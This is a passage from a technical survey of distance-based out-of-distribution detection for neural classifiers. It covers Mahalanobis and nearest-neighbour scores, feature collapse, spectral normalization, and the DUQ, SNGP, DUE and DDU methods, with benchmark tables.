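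Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, scaling reduced the original Mahalanobis score's average false-positive rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence. On NINCO, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%, and SwinV2's rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. The relative score improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9% over the five datasets. On eight CIFAR-100 classifiers, scaling reduced the original score's average rate from 52.5% to 44.1%.

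Scaling also helped with images that ought to be easy to reject, such as plain black ones, which often produce short feature vectors. SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests on such synthetic images without scaling and none with it, where failing a test meant accepting at least 10% of its images. Pearce and colleagues observed that short vectors usually lower softmax confidence, so a blank image can look doubtful by softmax confidence but familiar by Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often had longer feature vectors than familiar ones, so length alone is not a reliable warning either.

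Three of the 44 models did not benefit. Two were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied little, and the larger one's false-positive rate rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found a smaller average improvement on 12 transformer-based models, with the false-positive rate falling from 37.2% to 36.0%. They divide each vector by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives it length 1. The best value varied widely between models and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Choosing $\beta$ for each model from the training data reduced the average rate to 35.3%. Scaling to length 1 seems a sensible default, but it is worth checking first whether a network's feature lengths vary much.

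*MahaVar* (2026) builds on Mahalanobis++ by also using the distances to the other classes. A familiar input tends to be much closer to one class than to the rest, a pattern that the smallest distance cannot show by itself.

### When the assumptions fail

Scaling the features does not guarantee that all classes have the same shape. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9 along some direction, so the shared variance is 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the narrow class is four standard deviations out but scores only 16/5 = 3.2. An ordinary member of the wide class, 6 units from its mean, is two standard deviations out but scores 7.2. The method would accept unusual inputs near narrow classes and reject ordinary members of wide ones. Müller and Hein found signs of this in SwinV2. The 5% of ordinary test images that the method wrongly rejected came from only 634 of the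 1,000 classes before scaling and from 728 after.

Fitting a separate covariance matrix to each class would avoid this problem, and Mukhoti and colleagues do so in a method that also changes how the network is trained. But each matrix takes a lot of data to estimate, because with 512 features it has 131,328 distinct entries. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) explains that the estimate becomes unstable unless there are many more examples than features. If there are fewer examples than features, some directions have an estimated variance of zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that the score worked poorly with only five examples per class and 60 in total.

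Both papers use a remedy called shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a round one that has the same average variance:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of their variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ changes them to about 3.81 and 0.44, so the scores of 1 and 16 become about 1.05 and 9.1. A standard formula gives the $\alpha$ that should bring the estimate closest to the true covariance. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible, but it also makes the score less sensitive in the narrowest directions.

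Even with plenty of data, a few strange training examples can distort the covariance estimate. If one of 100 examples is 10 units from the mean in a direction where the variance is otherwise 0.25, the estimated variance rises to about 1.24. An input offset by 2 in that direction then scores about 3.2 instead of 16. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance raised the average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 0.688 to 0.798.

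A class may also form more than one cluster, as when "truck" covers both pickups and lorries. The class mean can then fall in the empty space between the clusters, where an input scores as more typical than a real truck. The simpler distance to the average training example has the same problem. Fitting several Gaussians to each class could fix this, but someone would have to choose how many, and each would be fitted to fewer examples. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to apply such mixtures to already trained networks had not succeeded at the scale of ImageNet.

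## Distance to individual training examples: nearest-neighbour scores

Nearest-neighbour scores compare an input with stored training examples instead of class means, so they need no assumption about the shape of a class. If the truck class contains separate clusters of pickups and lorries, an input in the gap between them counts as far from the trucks, even if it lies at the class mean. But these scores require storing the training features, and Euclidean distance, unlike Mahalanobis distance, ignores how much each feature normally varies.

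### Counting labels at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a method that checks whether the training data support a prediction at each stage of the network's processing. An engineer records every layer's output for all the training examples. For a new input, the method finds the $k$ training examples with the most similar output at each layer and looks up their labels. The nonconformity of a candidate class $j$ is the number of these neighbours, over all $L$ layers, that have a different label:

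$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{L} \#\{i \in N_\lambda(x) : y_i \ne j\}$$

Here $N_\lambda(x)$ is the set of neighbours at layer $\lambda$. The p-value of class $j$ is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity, computed with their true labels, is at least $\alpha(x, j)$. The method predicts the class with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility.

For example, with three layers and $k = 75$, an input has 225 neighbours. If 200 are 4s and 25 are 9s, the nonconformity is 25 for "4" and 200 for "9". If 150 of 750 calibration examples have a nonconformity of at least 25, and only 3 have one of at least 200, the p-values are 0.2 for "4" and 0.004 for "9". The method therefore predicts "4" with a credibility of 0.2. The training data support "4" far better than "9", but less well than they support the correct labels of most calibration examples.

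Despite the method's name, distance only determines which examples count as neighbours. As in Hellman's rule from 1970, a shoe whose neighbours were all 4s would get full credibility, however far away they were. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs having neighbours with mixed labels at some layer. (The SDM activation, covered later, also uses a count of matching neighbours.)

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. It changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. On pictures of letters, the digit classifier's average credibility was 6%, compared with an average softmax confidence of 33%. On digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. On CIFAR-10 images, the house-number classifier's average credibility was 15% and its average softmax confidence was 52%.

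These averages alone do not show which score better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because the two scores have different scales. Credibility varies widely even among ordinary inputs, whereas softmax confidence was above 0.8 for almost all ordinary test images, so a softmax confidence of 33% would also stand out.

The neighbours served as explanations and also helped find labelling mistakes. The researchers looked for test images where the method gave high credibility to a class other than the recorded one. They found a 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1.

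The neighbour method also classified some adversarial images correctly. One attack reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to 0.7%, but the neighbour method classified 94.4% of the altered images correctly. In the early layers, many of these images' neighbours still had the original label. Against another attack, the neighbour method's accuracy was only 16.8%, though most of its wrong predictions had low credibility. An attack on the first layer's output, and so on the neighbour search, succeeded on 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers. Many of the resulting images also looked ambiguous to people. Papernot and Frosst stress that the underlying network is unchanged and that they do not claim it is robust.

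### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, used distances to judge whether a classifier's prediction is likely to be right. Their trust score is

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example. If the nearest other class is 6 units away and the predicted class is 2 units away, the score is 3. If the classifier had chosen the other class instead, the score would be 2/6, or about 0.33. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one.

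A single stray example can distort this ratio. If an example mislabelled as another class lay 1 unit from the input, the score would fall from 3 to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues therefore filter each class first, removing the fraction $\alpha$ of examples that are farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class. A stray example surrounded by another class is usually far from others with its own label, so this step tends to remove it.

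Because the score is a ratio, it is a poor measure of how far the input is from the training data. Distances of 600 and 200 also give a score of 3. When an input is very far from all the data, the ratio of its distances to different classes approaches 1. For example, distances of 104 and 100 give a score of 1.04. An ambiguous input halfway between two classes also scores about 1, so the trust score, unlike the two older reject tests, does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones.

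Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. Even the best possible classifier makes errors on ambiguous inputs, so a prediction with a high score can still be wrong.

On five standard datasets with relatively few features, the trust score was better at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones than the confidence scores of the classifiers themselves, which were neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as a digit classifier became more accurate. With larger image networks, the score gave little or no improvement on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and the researchers describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) proposes a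 successor that combines the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class with the classifier's own probabilities.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, returned to the size of the distance and ignored the labels. They scale every feature vector to length 1, as Mahalanobis++ also does, and score an input by the distance between its scaled vector $\hat z$ and that of its $k$-th nearest training example:

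$$r_k(z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The distance between vectors of length 1 depends only on the angle between them. Two vectors at 60 degrees are 1 apart, and two at a right angle are about 1.41 apart. Before scaling, familiar images in these experiments had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and that length alone could put them far from one another. Scaling the vectors to length 1 reduced the average false-positive rate by about 61 percentage points.

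The score also gives a rough estimate of density. If the $k$ nearest of $n$ examples lie within a distance $r_k$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, the density there is roughly proportional to $k/(n\,r_k^d)$. Rejecting inputs with a large $r_k$ is therefore a version of Dubuisson and Masson's density test. Sun and colleagues show that if OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions, their rule matches the optimal rule computed from estimated densities. Real OOD inputs may instead lie close to the known classes.

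Sun and colleagues tested the score on ImageNet classifiers with four sets of unfamiliar images: iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns). The table gives false-positive rates in percent. The energy score summarises all the logits in one number. Contrastive training pulls examples of the same class together in feature space.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
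|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
| k-th neighbour | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive training | 57.2 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 36.4 | 63.2 |
| k-th neighbour, contrastive training | 30.2 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 15.6 | 38.5 |

The paper's main result was the drop from 63.2% to 38.5% on the contrastively trained network. On the ordinary network, the score beat softmax confidence overall only because of its result on Textures. On the other three sets it averaged 68.9%, slightly worse than softmax confidence at 66.6%.

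Later comparisons show a similar pattern. In *GOOD* (2025), neighbour distance separated Textures from ordinary images more clearly than the energy score did, but the energy score was better on iNaturalist, Places and SUN. In an ImageNet comparison in *RankOOD* (2025), the neighbour score had a false-positive rate of 27.3% on images clearly different from the training data, against 35.4% for softmax confidence. On images closer to the training data (near-OOD), the neighbour score did worse, at 60.2% against 54.8%.

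*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reports results averaged over three kinds of ImageNet classifier. The neighbour score had the best AUROC of 12 methods on Textures, 0.937, but its average over five datasets was only 0.791, below softmax confidence (0.817) and the relative Mahalanobis score with unit-length features (0.868). The paper's own method, which measures how much an input would add to the diversity of each class's features, averaged 0.885. The neighbour score did better on smaller tasks such as CIFAR-10, where it averaged 0.922, compared with 0.898 for softmax confidence and 0.931 for the new method.

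None of these scores is reliable on the hardest near-OOD images. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Mahalanobis scores with unit-length features had the lowest false-positive rate on six of the classifiers, and the neighbour score did not have the lowest rate on any. The best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images.

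Results on images may also not carry over to other data. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors, including the neighbour score, on brain-signal classifiers. They left one imagined movement out of training and tried to detect it. Many detectors were ineffective because the signals are so noisy that familiar movements could get higher uncertainty scores than the unfamiliar one. The best method was MC Dropout, which compares predictions made with different parts of the network randomly switched off.

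### Adding a Mahalanobis signal

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add a neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score. Apart from a constant, their score is

$$-\sqrt{n}\,\log r_k - \tfrac12 D^2$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all the training data. A higher score means a more familiar input. The neighbour distance uses unit-length features from the layer before the last. The Mahalanobis distance uses the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, which keep some information about magnitude that the scaling removes. The researchers also add 1 to each variance in the covariance matrix, a simple form of shrinkage.

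They avoid weights that the user must choose, but $\sqrt{n}$ still acts as a fixed weight. With 512 features, halving the neighbour distance raises the score by about 15.7, the same increase as reducing $D^2$ by 31.4. The paper lists as a limitation that it lacks a data-driven way to combine the two signals.

The table gives AUROCs for the two parts and the combination:

| Training data | OOD data | Mahalanobis part | k-th neighbour | COMBOOD |
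|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.848 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.882 | 0.980 | 0.984 |

The combination helped most when the Mahalanobis part was strong. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.842 to 0.977. For handwritten digits, the Mahalanobis part alone reached only 0.604, and adding it lowered the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.777. The ImageNet gains were small. In a separate test on 500 document images, COMBOOD made 39 errors, compared with 79 for the neighbour score.

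### Storage, search and the choice of k

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. If each has a feature vector of 2,048 four-byte numbers, storing them takes

$$1.28 \times 10^6 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 10.5 \text{ GB}$$

For ImageNet, a Mahalanobis score needs only 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, about 25 MB in total. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors needs much more memory, because early layers can have tens of thousands of outputs. Storing a single layer with 50,000 outputs for every training image would take 256 GB.

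Two-byte numbers halve the storage, and keeping a random 1% of the examples reduces it to about 105 MB. Sun and colleagues found that this subsampling barely changed the average false-positive rate on the ordinary ImageNet network, from 54.7% to 54.3%. The time per image fell from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence. Their Mahalanobis score took 35.8 milliseconds. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) found that the search can still add substantially to the running time of small, fast networks, but in its test on a subset of ImageNet, a neighbour score took less than 5% longer than the energy score.

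An exact search compares the input with every stored vector, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications for the full ImageNet set. An approximate search examines only some of the vectors. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones usually land together. The search then measures distances only to vectors in the input's bucket, so it may miss a true neighbour in another bucket.

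The best $k$ depends on how many examples are stored. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 for the full ImageNet set and 10 for the 1% sample, which is 0.08% of the stored examples in both cases. With a small $k$, one or two stray examples can make an empty region look familiar, while a large $k$ can make a genuine but small group look unfamiliar. If only 20 training images show a rare kind of truck, the thousandth neighbour of another such truck must be a different kind of image.

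### Why high dimensions make distances less informative

As the number of dimensions grows, the nearest and farthest training examples can be at similar distances from an input. Suppose every feature is independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. With 2,048 features, a typical input is about 64 units from an average training example. Among 1.28 million examples, the nearest would be about 60 units away and the farthest about 68. The differences in individual features largely average out, so a large difference in a few informative features changes the distance only slightly.

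Covering the space with training examples gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the typical distance to the nearest example takes about $2^d$ times as many examples in $d$ dimensions, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

Real features are not independent, and they may vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Jiang and colleagues proved that the accuracy of their filtering step depends on this smaller number, even when some noise spreads the data through the full space. But their trust score still added little to the classifier's own confidence on image features reduced to 20 dimensions, so high dimension is not the only obstacle.

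## Training networks so that features preserve distance

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure distance in whatever feature space training has produced. If a digit classifier gives a shoe the same feature vector as a 4, the shoe will get the same scores as the 4 and won't be flagged as unfamiliar. Pearce and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall of softmax entropy to this kind of overlap. Several research groups have therefore changed the training so that distances between feature vectors reflect distances between inputs.

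### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same feature vector. Classification training encourages it, because a network can lower its loss without keeping information irrelevant to the labels. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually within a few units of 0, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier can discard $x_2$. If it does, it gives (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), although no training example was near (1, 1000).

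Whether this is a fault depends on what $x_2$ measures. A value of 1,000 should trigger a warning if $x_2$ is a patient's test result, but the network is right to ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are not enough to determine which case applies.

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) distinguishes feature collapse from the related effect of neural collapse. Neural collapse can occur late in training, when a classifier already labels nearly all its training examples correctly but its loss keeps falling. The feature vectors of each class then shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out as evenly as possible. The last layer's weights line up with those means, so the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean. Neural collapse describes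 training examples of the same class, so it doesn't prove that a shoe's features will fall among those of the 4s. But the variation lost within each class may include what would have distinguished the shoe from a 4.

Mukhoti and colleagues saw feature collapse in their experiments with ambiguous digits and clothing. The feature densities of the digits and the clothing overlapped in two older networks, LeNet and VGG-16, but not in a ResNet-18 trained with the kind of constraint described next.

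### Limits on stretching and shrinking

The usual remedy is to require the network's feature map $h$ to be bi-Lipschitz, which means that for any two inputs

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2$$

The lower bound prevents collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features that are some distance apart. The upper bound prevents a trivial change, such as faint pixel noise, from moving the features a long way. An upper bound alone is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same features satisfies any upper bound.

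Residual networks offer a convenient way to obtain both bounds. Each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input and outputs $x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their corrections differ by at most $cd$, so the outputs are between $(1-c)d$ and $(1+c)d$ apart. As Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, explain, the bounds of successive layers multiply. For three blocks this gives:

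| Limit $c$ | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.1^3 = 0.001$ | $1.9^3 = 6.859$ |
| 0.1 | $0.9^3 = 0.729$ | $1.1^3 = 1.331$ |

With $c = 0.9$, two photographs 10 units apart could end up anywhere from 0.01 to 68.59 units apart, so the guarantee still permits almost complete collapse. With $c = 0.1$, they would end up between 7.29 and 13.31 units apart. But a small $c$ keeps each block close to copying its input, which limits what the network can learn.

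Engineers usually limit $c$ by spectral normalization. The most that a weight matrix $W$ can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$. Whenever this value exceeds $c$ during training, the method rescales the matrix:

$$W \leftarrow c\,\frac{W}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}$$

If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, a limit of 0.9 reduces these factors to 0.9 and 0.15. A ReLU applied afterwards cannot increase any distance.

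The full guarantee rarely holds in practice because it requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. A small colour photograph has 3,072 numbers, while its feature vector may have 640. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible in such networks, and probably undesirable, so they aim for approximate preservation with a looser limit. Once $c$ reaches 1, however, the lower bound $1 - c$ is no longer positive, so it no longer rules out collapse. Wang and colleagues also found that spectral normalization restricts a network much more than the intended bounds require.

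For images, the preserved distance is usually the distance between pixel values, which predicted an image's label poorly in Variational AI's comparison. The constraint can stop the network from discarding differences between images, whether or not those differences matter.

### DUQ: a centroid for each class

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, is a modern version of the radial basis function network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues removed the softmax layer and gave each class $c$ a learned weight matrix $W_c$ and a centroid $e_c$, which is a running average of the class's transformed feature vectors. The score for class $c$ is

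$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c\, h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.011. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and treats a low highest score as uncertainty. The scores need not sum to one, so a shoe can score close to 0 for every digit.

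Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, pushing the correct class's score towards 1 and the others towards 0. To discourage collapse, the researchers add a gradient penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Bigr\rVert^2 - 1\right)^{2}$$

The gradient measures how quickly the total score changes as the input changes. The penalty discourages changes that are too fast or too slow. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, a penalty that discouraged only fast changes gave significantly worse uncertainty estimates.

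Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative. At any input, the gradient points in a single direction, and the penalty doesn't affect how the network responds to changes at right angles to that direction. For an input with 3,072 numbers, the features could still collapse in the other 3,071 directions.

DUQ has also been hard to scale up. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get its training to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and attributes it to the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalization and choosing the settings carefully made training possible. The AUROC for detecting house numbers then averaged 0.887 but varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 0.063. *A provable control of sensitivity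 of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network that has both distance limits built into its weights.

DUQ can also confuse ambiguous inputs with novel ones. A scrawl between a 4 and a 9 might differ from both centroids by 0.3 per coordinate, giving it a score of 0.011 for each class. A shoe that differs from its nearest centroid by the same amount would also have a highest score of 0.011. Training can move the centroids of easily confused classes closer together, but van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to separate uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by novelty. *probly* (2026), which still uses DUQ, therefore treats the DUQ score as a measure of total uncertainty.

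### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

Liu and colleagues designed SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, to meet their own requirement of distance awareness. It uses spectral normalization in the hidden layers and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which assumes that inputs with similar features have similar logits. The assumed similarity is

$$k(h, h') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 \lVert h - h' \rVert^2\right)$$

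When an input's features are far from all the training features, their similarity is close to 0. The training data then provide almost no information about the logits, so the variance of the logits returns to its starting value.

An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. The work grows with the cube of the number of examples, so 50,000 images would need more than $10^{14}$ operations. SNGP instead approximates the similarity with $D$ random features:

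$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(W h + b), \qquad \phi(h)^\top \phi(h') \approx k(h, h')$$

The method draws $W$ and $b$ at random once and never trains them. Each logit is a weighted sum $\phi(h)^\top\beta$, so only the weights $\beta$ remain to be learned in this layer. The Laplace approximation, which Kristiadi and colleagues applied to an ordinary last layer, then gives the uncertainty in $\beta$. For two classes,

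$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i (1-p_i)\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad \mathrm{var}(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. Each training example lowers the variance for inputs with similar features. Suppose 100 training examples share one feature vector and each has a predicted probability of 0.5. Starting from a variance of 1, the variance there falls to 1/26, or about 0.04. One unit away it is about 0.65, and three units away it is still 0.9999.

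The classifier uses the variance to moderate its probabilities. The cosines keep the length of $\phi$ at about 1, so the logits can't grow without limit, as they can in a ReLU network when the input moves along a ray.

Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the crescent problem. With spectral normalization alone, the network remained highly confident far from the training data because of its ordinary last layer. With the Gaussian process alone, it also remained confident in some areas without training data, because collapsed features placed inputs there close to the training data. The network became less confident away from the data only when they made both changes.

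### DUE: inducing points

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that random features can make a model too certain away from its training data when the training set is large. SNGP trained on 1,000 one-dimensional examples with a gap in the middle was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million examples it was as certain there as among the data. SNGP's last layer has a fixed number of weights to learn, and enough data can determine all of them, even if none of the data come from the gap.

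Their alternative, DUE, summarises the training data with $m$ inducing points, which are artificial examples placed in feature space. Training adjusts their positions and also learns a covariance matrix $S$ for the function's values at those points. The variance for a new input is

$$\mathrm{var}(x) = k(x,x) - k_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,(K_{ZZ} - S)\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}\, k_Z(x)$$

where $k_Z(x)$ lists the input's similarities to the inducing points and $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarities among those points. If the input is far from all of them, $k_Z(x)$ is close to zero and the variance returns to its starting value, however many training examples there were. The cost of the matrix calculation grows with $m^2N$ instead of $N^3$. On CIFAR-10, DUE needed only 10 inducing points and ran 3% slower than a softmax network.

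Training a Gaussian process and a network together can actively cause collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that once the model fits the data, what remains to minimise is

$$\log \bigl\lvert K + \sigma^2 I \bigr\rvert$$

where $K$ holds the similarities among the training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two examples with similarity $k$ and no noise, the determinant is $1 - k^2$. It is 0.9999 when $k = 0.01$ and about 0.02 when $k = 0.99$, so the network can reduce this term by moving the features together.

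Without distance constraints, two earlier methods of this type had AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876 at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. With residual connections and spectral normalization, their AUROCs rose to 0.959 and 0.958. The unconstrained versions used a different architecture, VGG-19, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the normalization.

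Unlike SNGP, DUE also limits batch normalization layers, which rescale the features during training. In trained ResNets, some of these layers stretched distances by a factor of about 12, enough to undo the limits on the other layers.

### DDU: an ordinary classifier with a density model

DDU, or deep deterministic uncertainty, keeps the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues train a residual network with spectral normalization in the usual way, then fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class. The density of a new feature vector $z$ is

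$$q(z) = \sum_{y} q(y)\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of training examples in class $y$. This is close to the Mahalanobis score, but each class has its own covariance matrix, which Mukhoti and colleagues found better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than a shared one. It also needs no OOD images for tuning.

If the density is low, the classifier's probabilities shouldn't be trusted. If it is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. Together, the two measures should distinguish the scrawl from the shoe. Class probabilities could also be computed from the Gaussians, but the Gaussians that best describe the features generally don't give the best-calibrated probabilities, so DDU uses the Gaussians only for density and the softmax for class probabilities.

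Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods using Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
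| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

On house numbers, DUQ and SNGP did no better than softmax entropy. DDU matched the ensemble, which requires training and running five networks. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training data more closely, the ensemble did best. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on Tiny-ImageNet, DDU scored 0.831, against 0.830 for the ensemble, 0.815 for softmax entropy and 0.789 for SNGP.

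All the methods did poorly on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50, DDU scored 0.594, and softmax entropy scored 0.507, barely above chance. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored only 0.517.

DDU's advantage over softmax entropy was clearer in a test where each method's uncertainty scores determined which examples to label next. The pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples, while softmax entropy never got much beyond 50%. An ambiguous digit has high entropy however many similar digits the network has trained on, so entropy is a poor guide to which labels would add new information. DUQ and SNGP also did much worse than DDU on this test.

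### Shifted data and wrong answers

A score that detects house numbers well may still be poor at detecting a classifier's errors. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this on data that drifted gradually away from the training data. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they corrupted the test images in 15 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five levels of severity. They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs from Cityscapes and scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. The simulator's training scenes were set at midday, and its test scenes became progressively darker or rainier.

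The researchers describe their results as measuring calibration, but what they measured was how well uncertainty ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over five runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA, darkness and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
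| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worst on all four tests. On the simulated scenes it was worse than chance, so correctly labelled pixels tended to get slightly higher uncertainty than wrongly labelled ones. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-network method that consistently beat softmax entropy, although it was 0.001 behind on the simulated scenes.

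One explanation for the weak results of density-based methods is that density does not depend on the network's prediction. A patch of road at dusk may look unlike any road in the training data, yet the network may still label it correctly. In a test of error detection, flagging that patch counts as a false alarm. SNGP derives its uncertainty from the class probabilities, which may explain why it did better.

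The study evaluated DDU using feature density alone, without the softmax entropy that Mukhoti and colleagues recommend for familiar inputs. The test is therefore somewhat unfair to DDU as a complete method, but it still gives reason for caution about using feature density alone to catch errors. In the 2023 version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU outperformed both ensembles and MC Dropout at labelling the pixels of everyday photographs. That result is encouraging, but it does not overturn the one on simulated driving scenes.

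### Does the distance constraint help?

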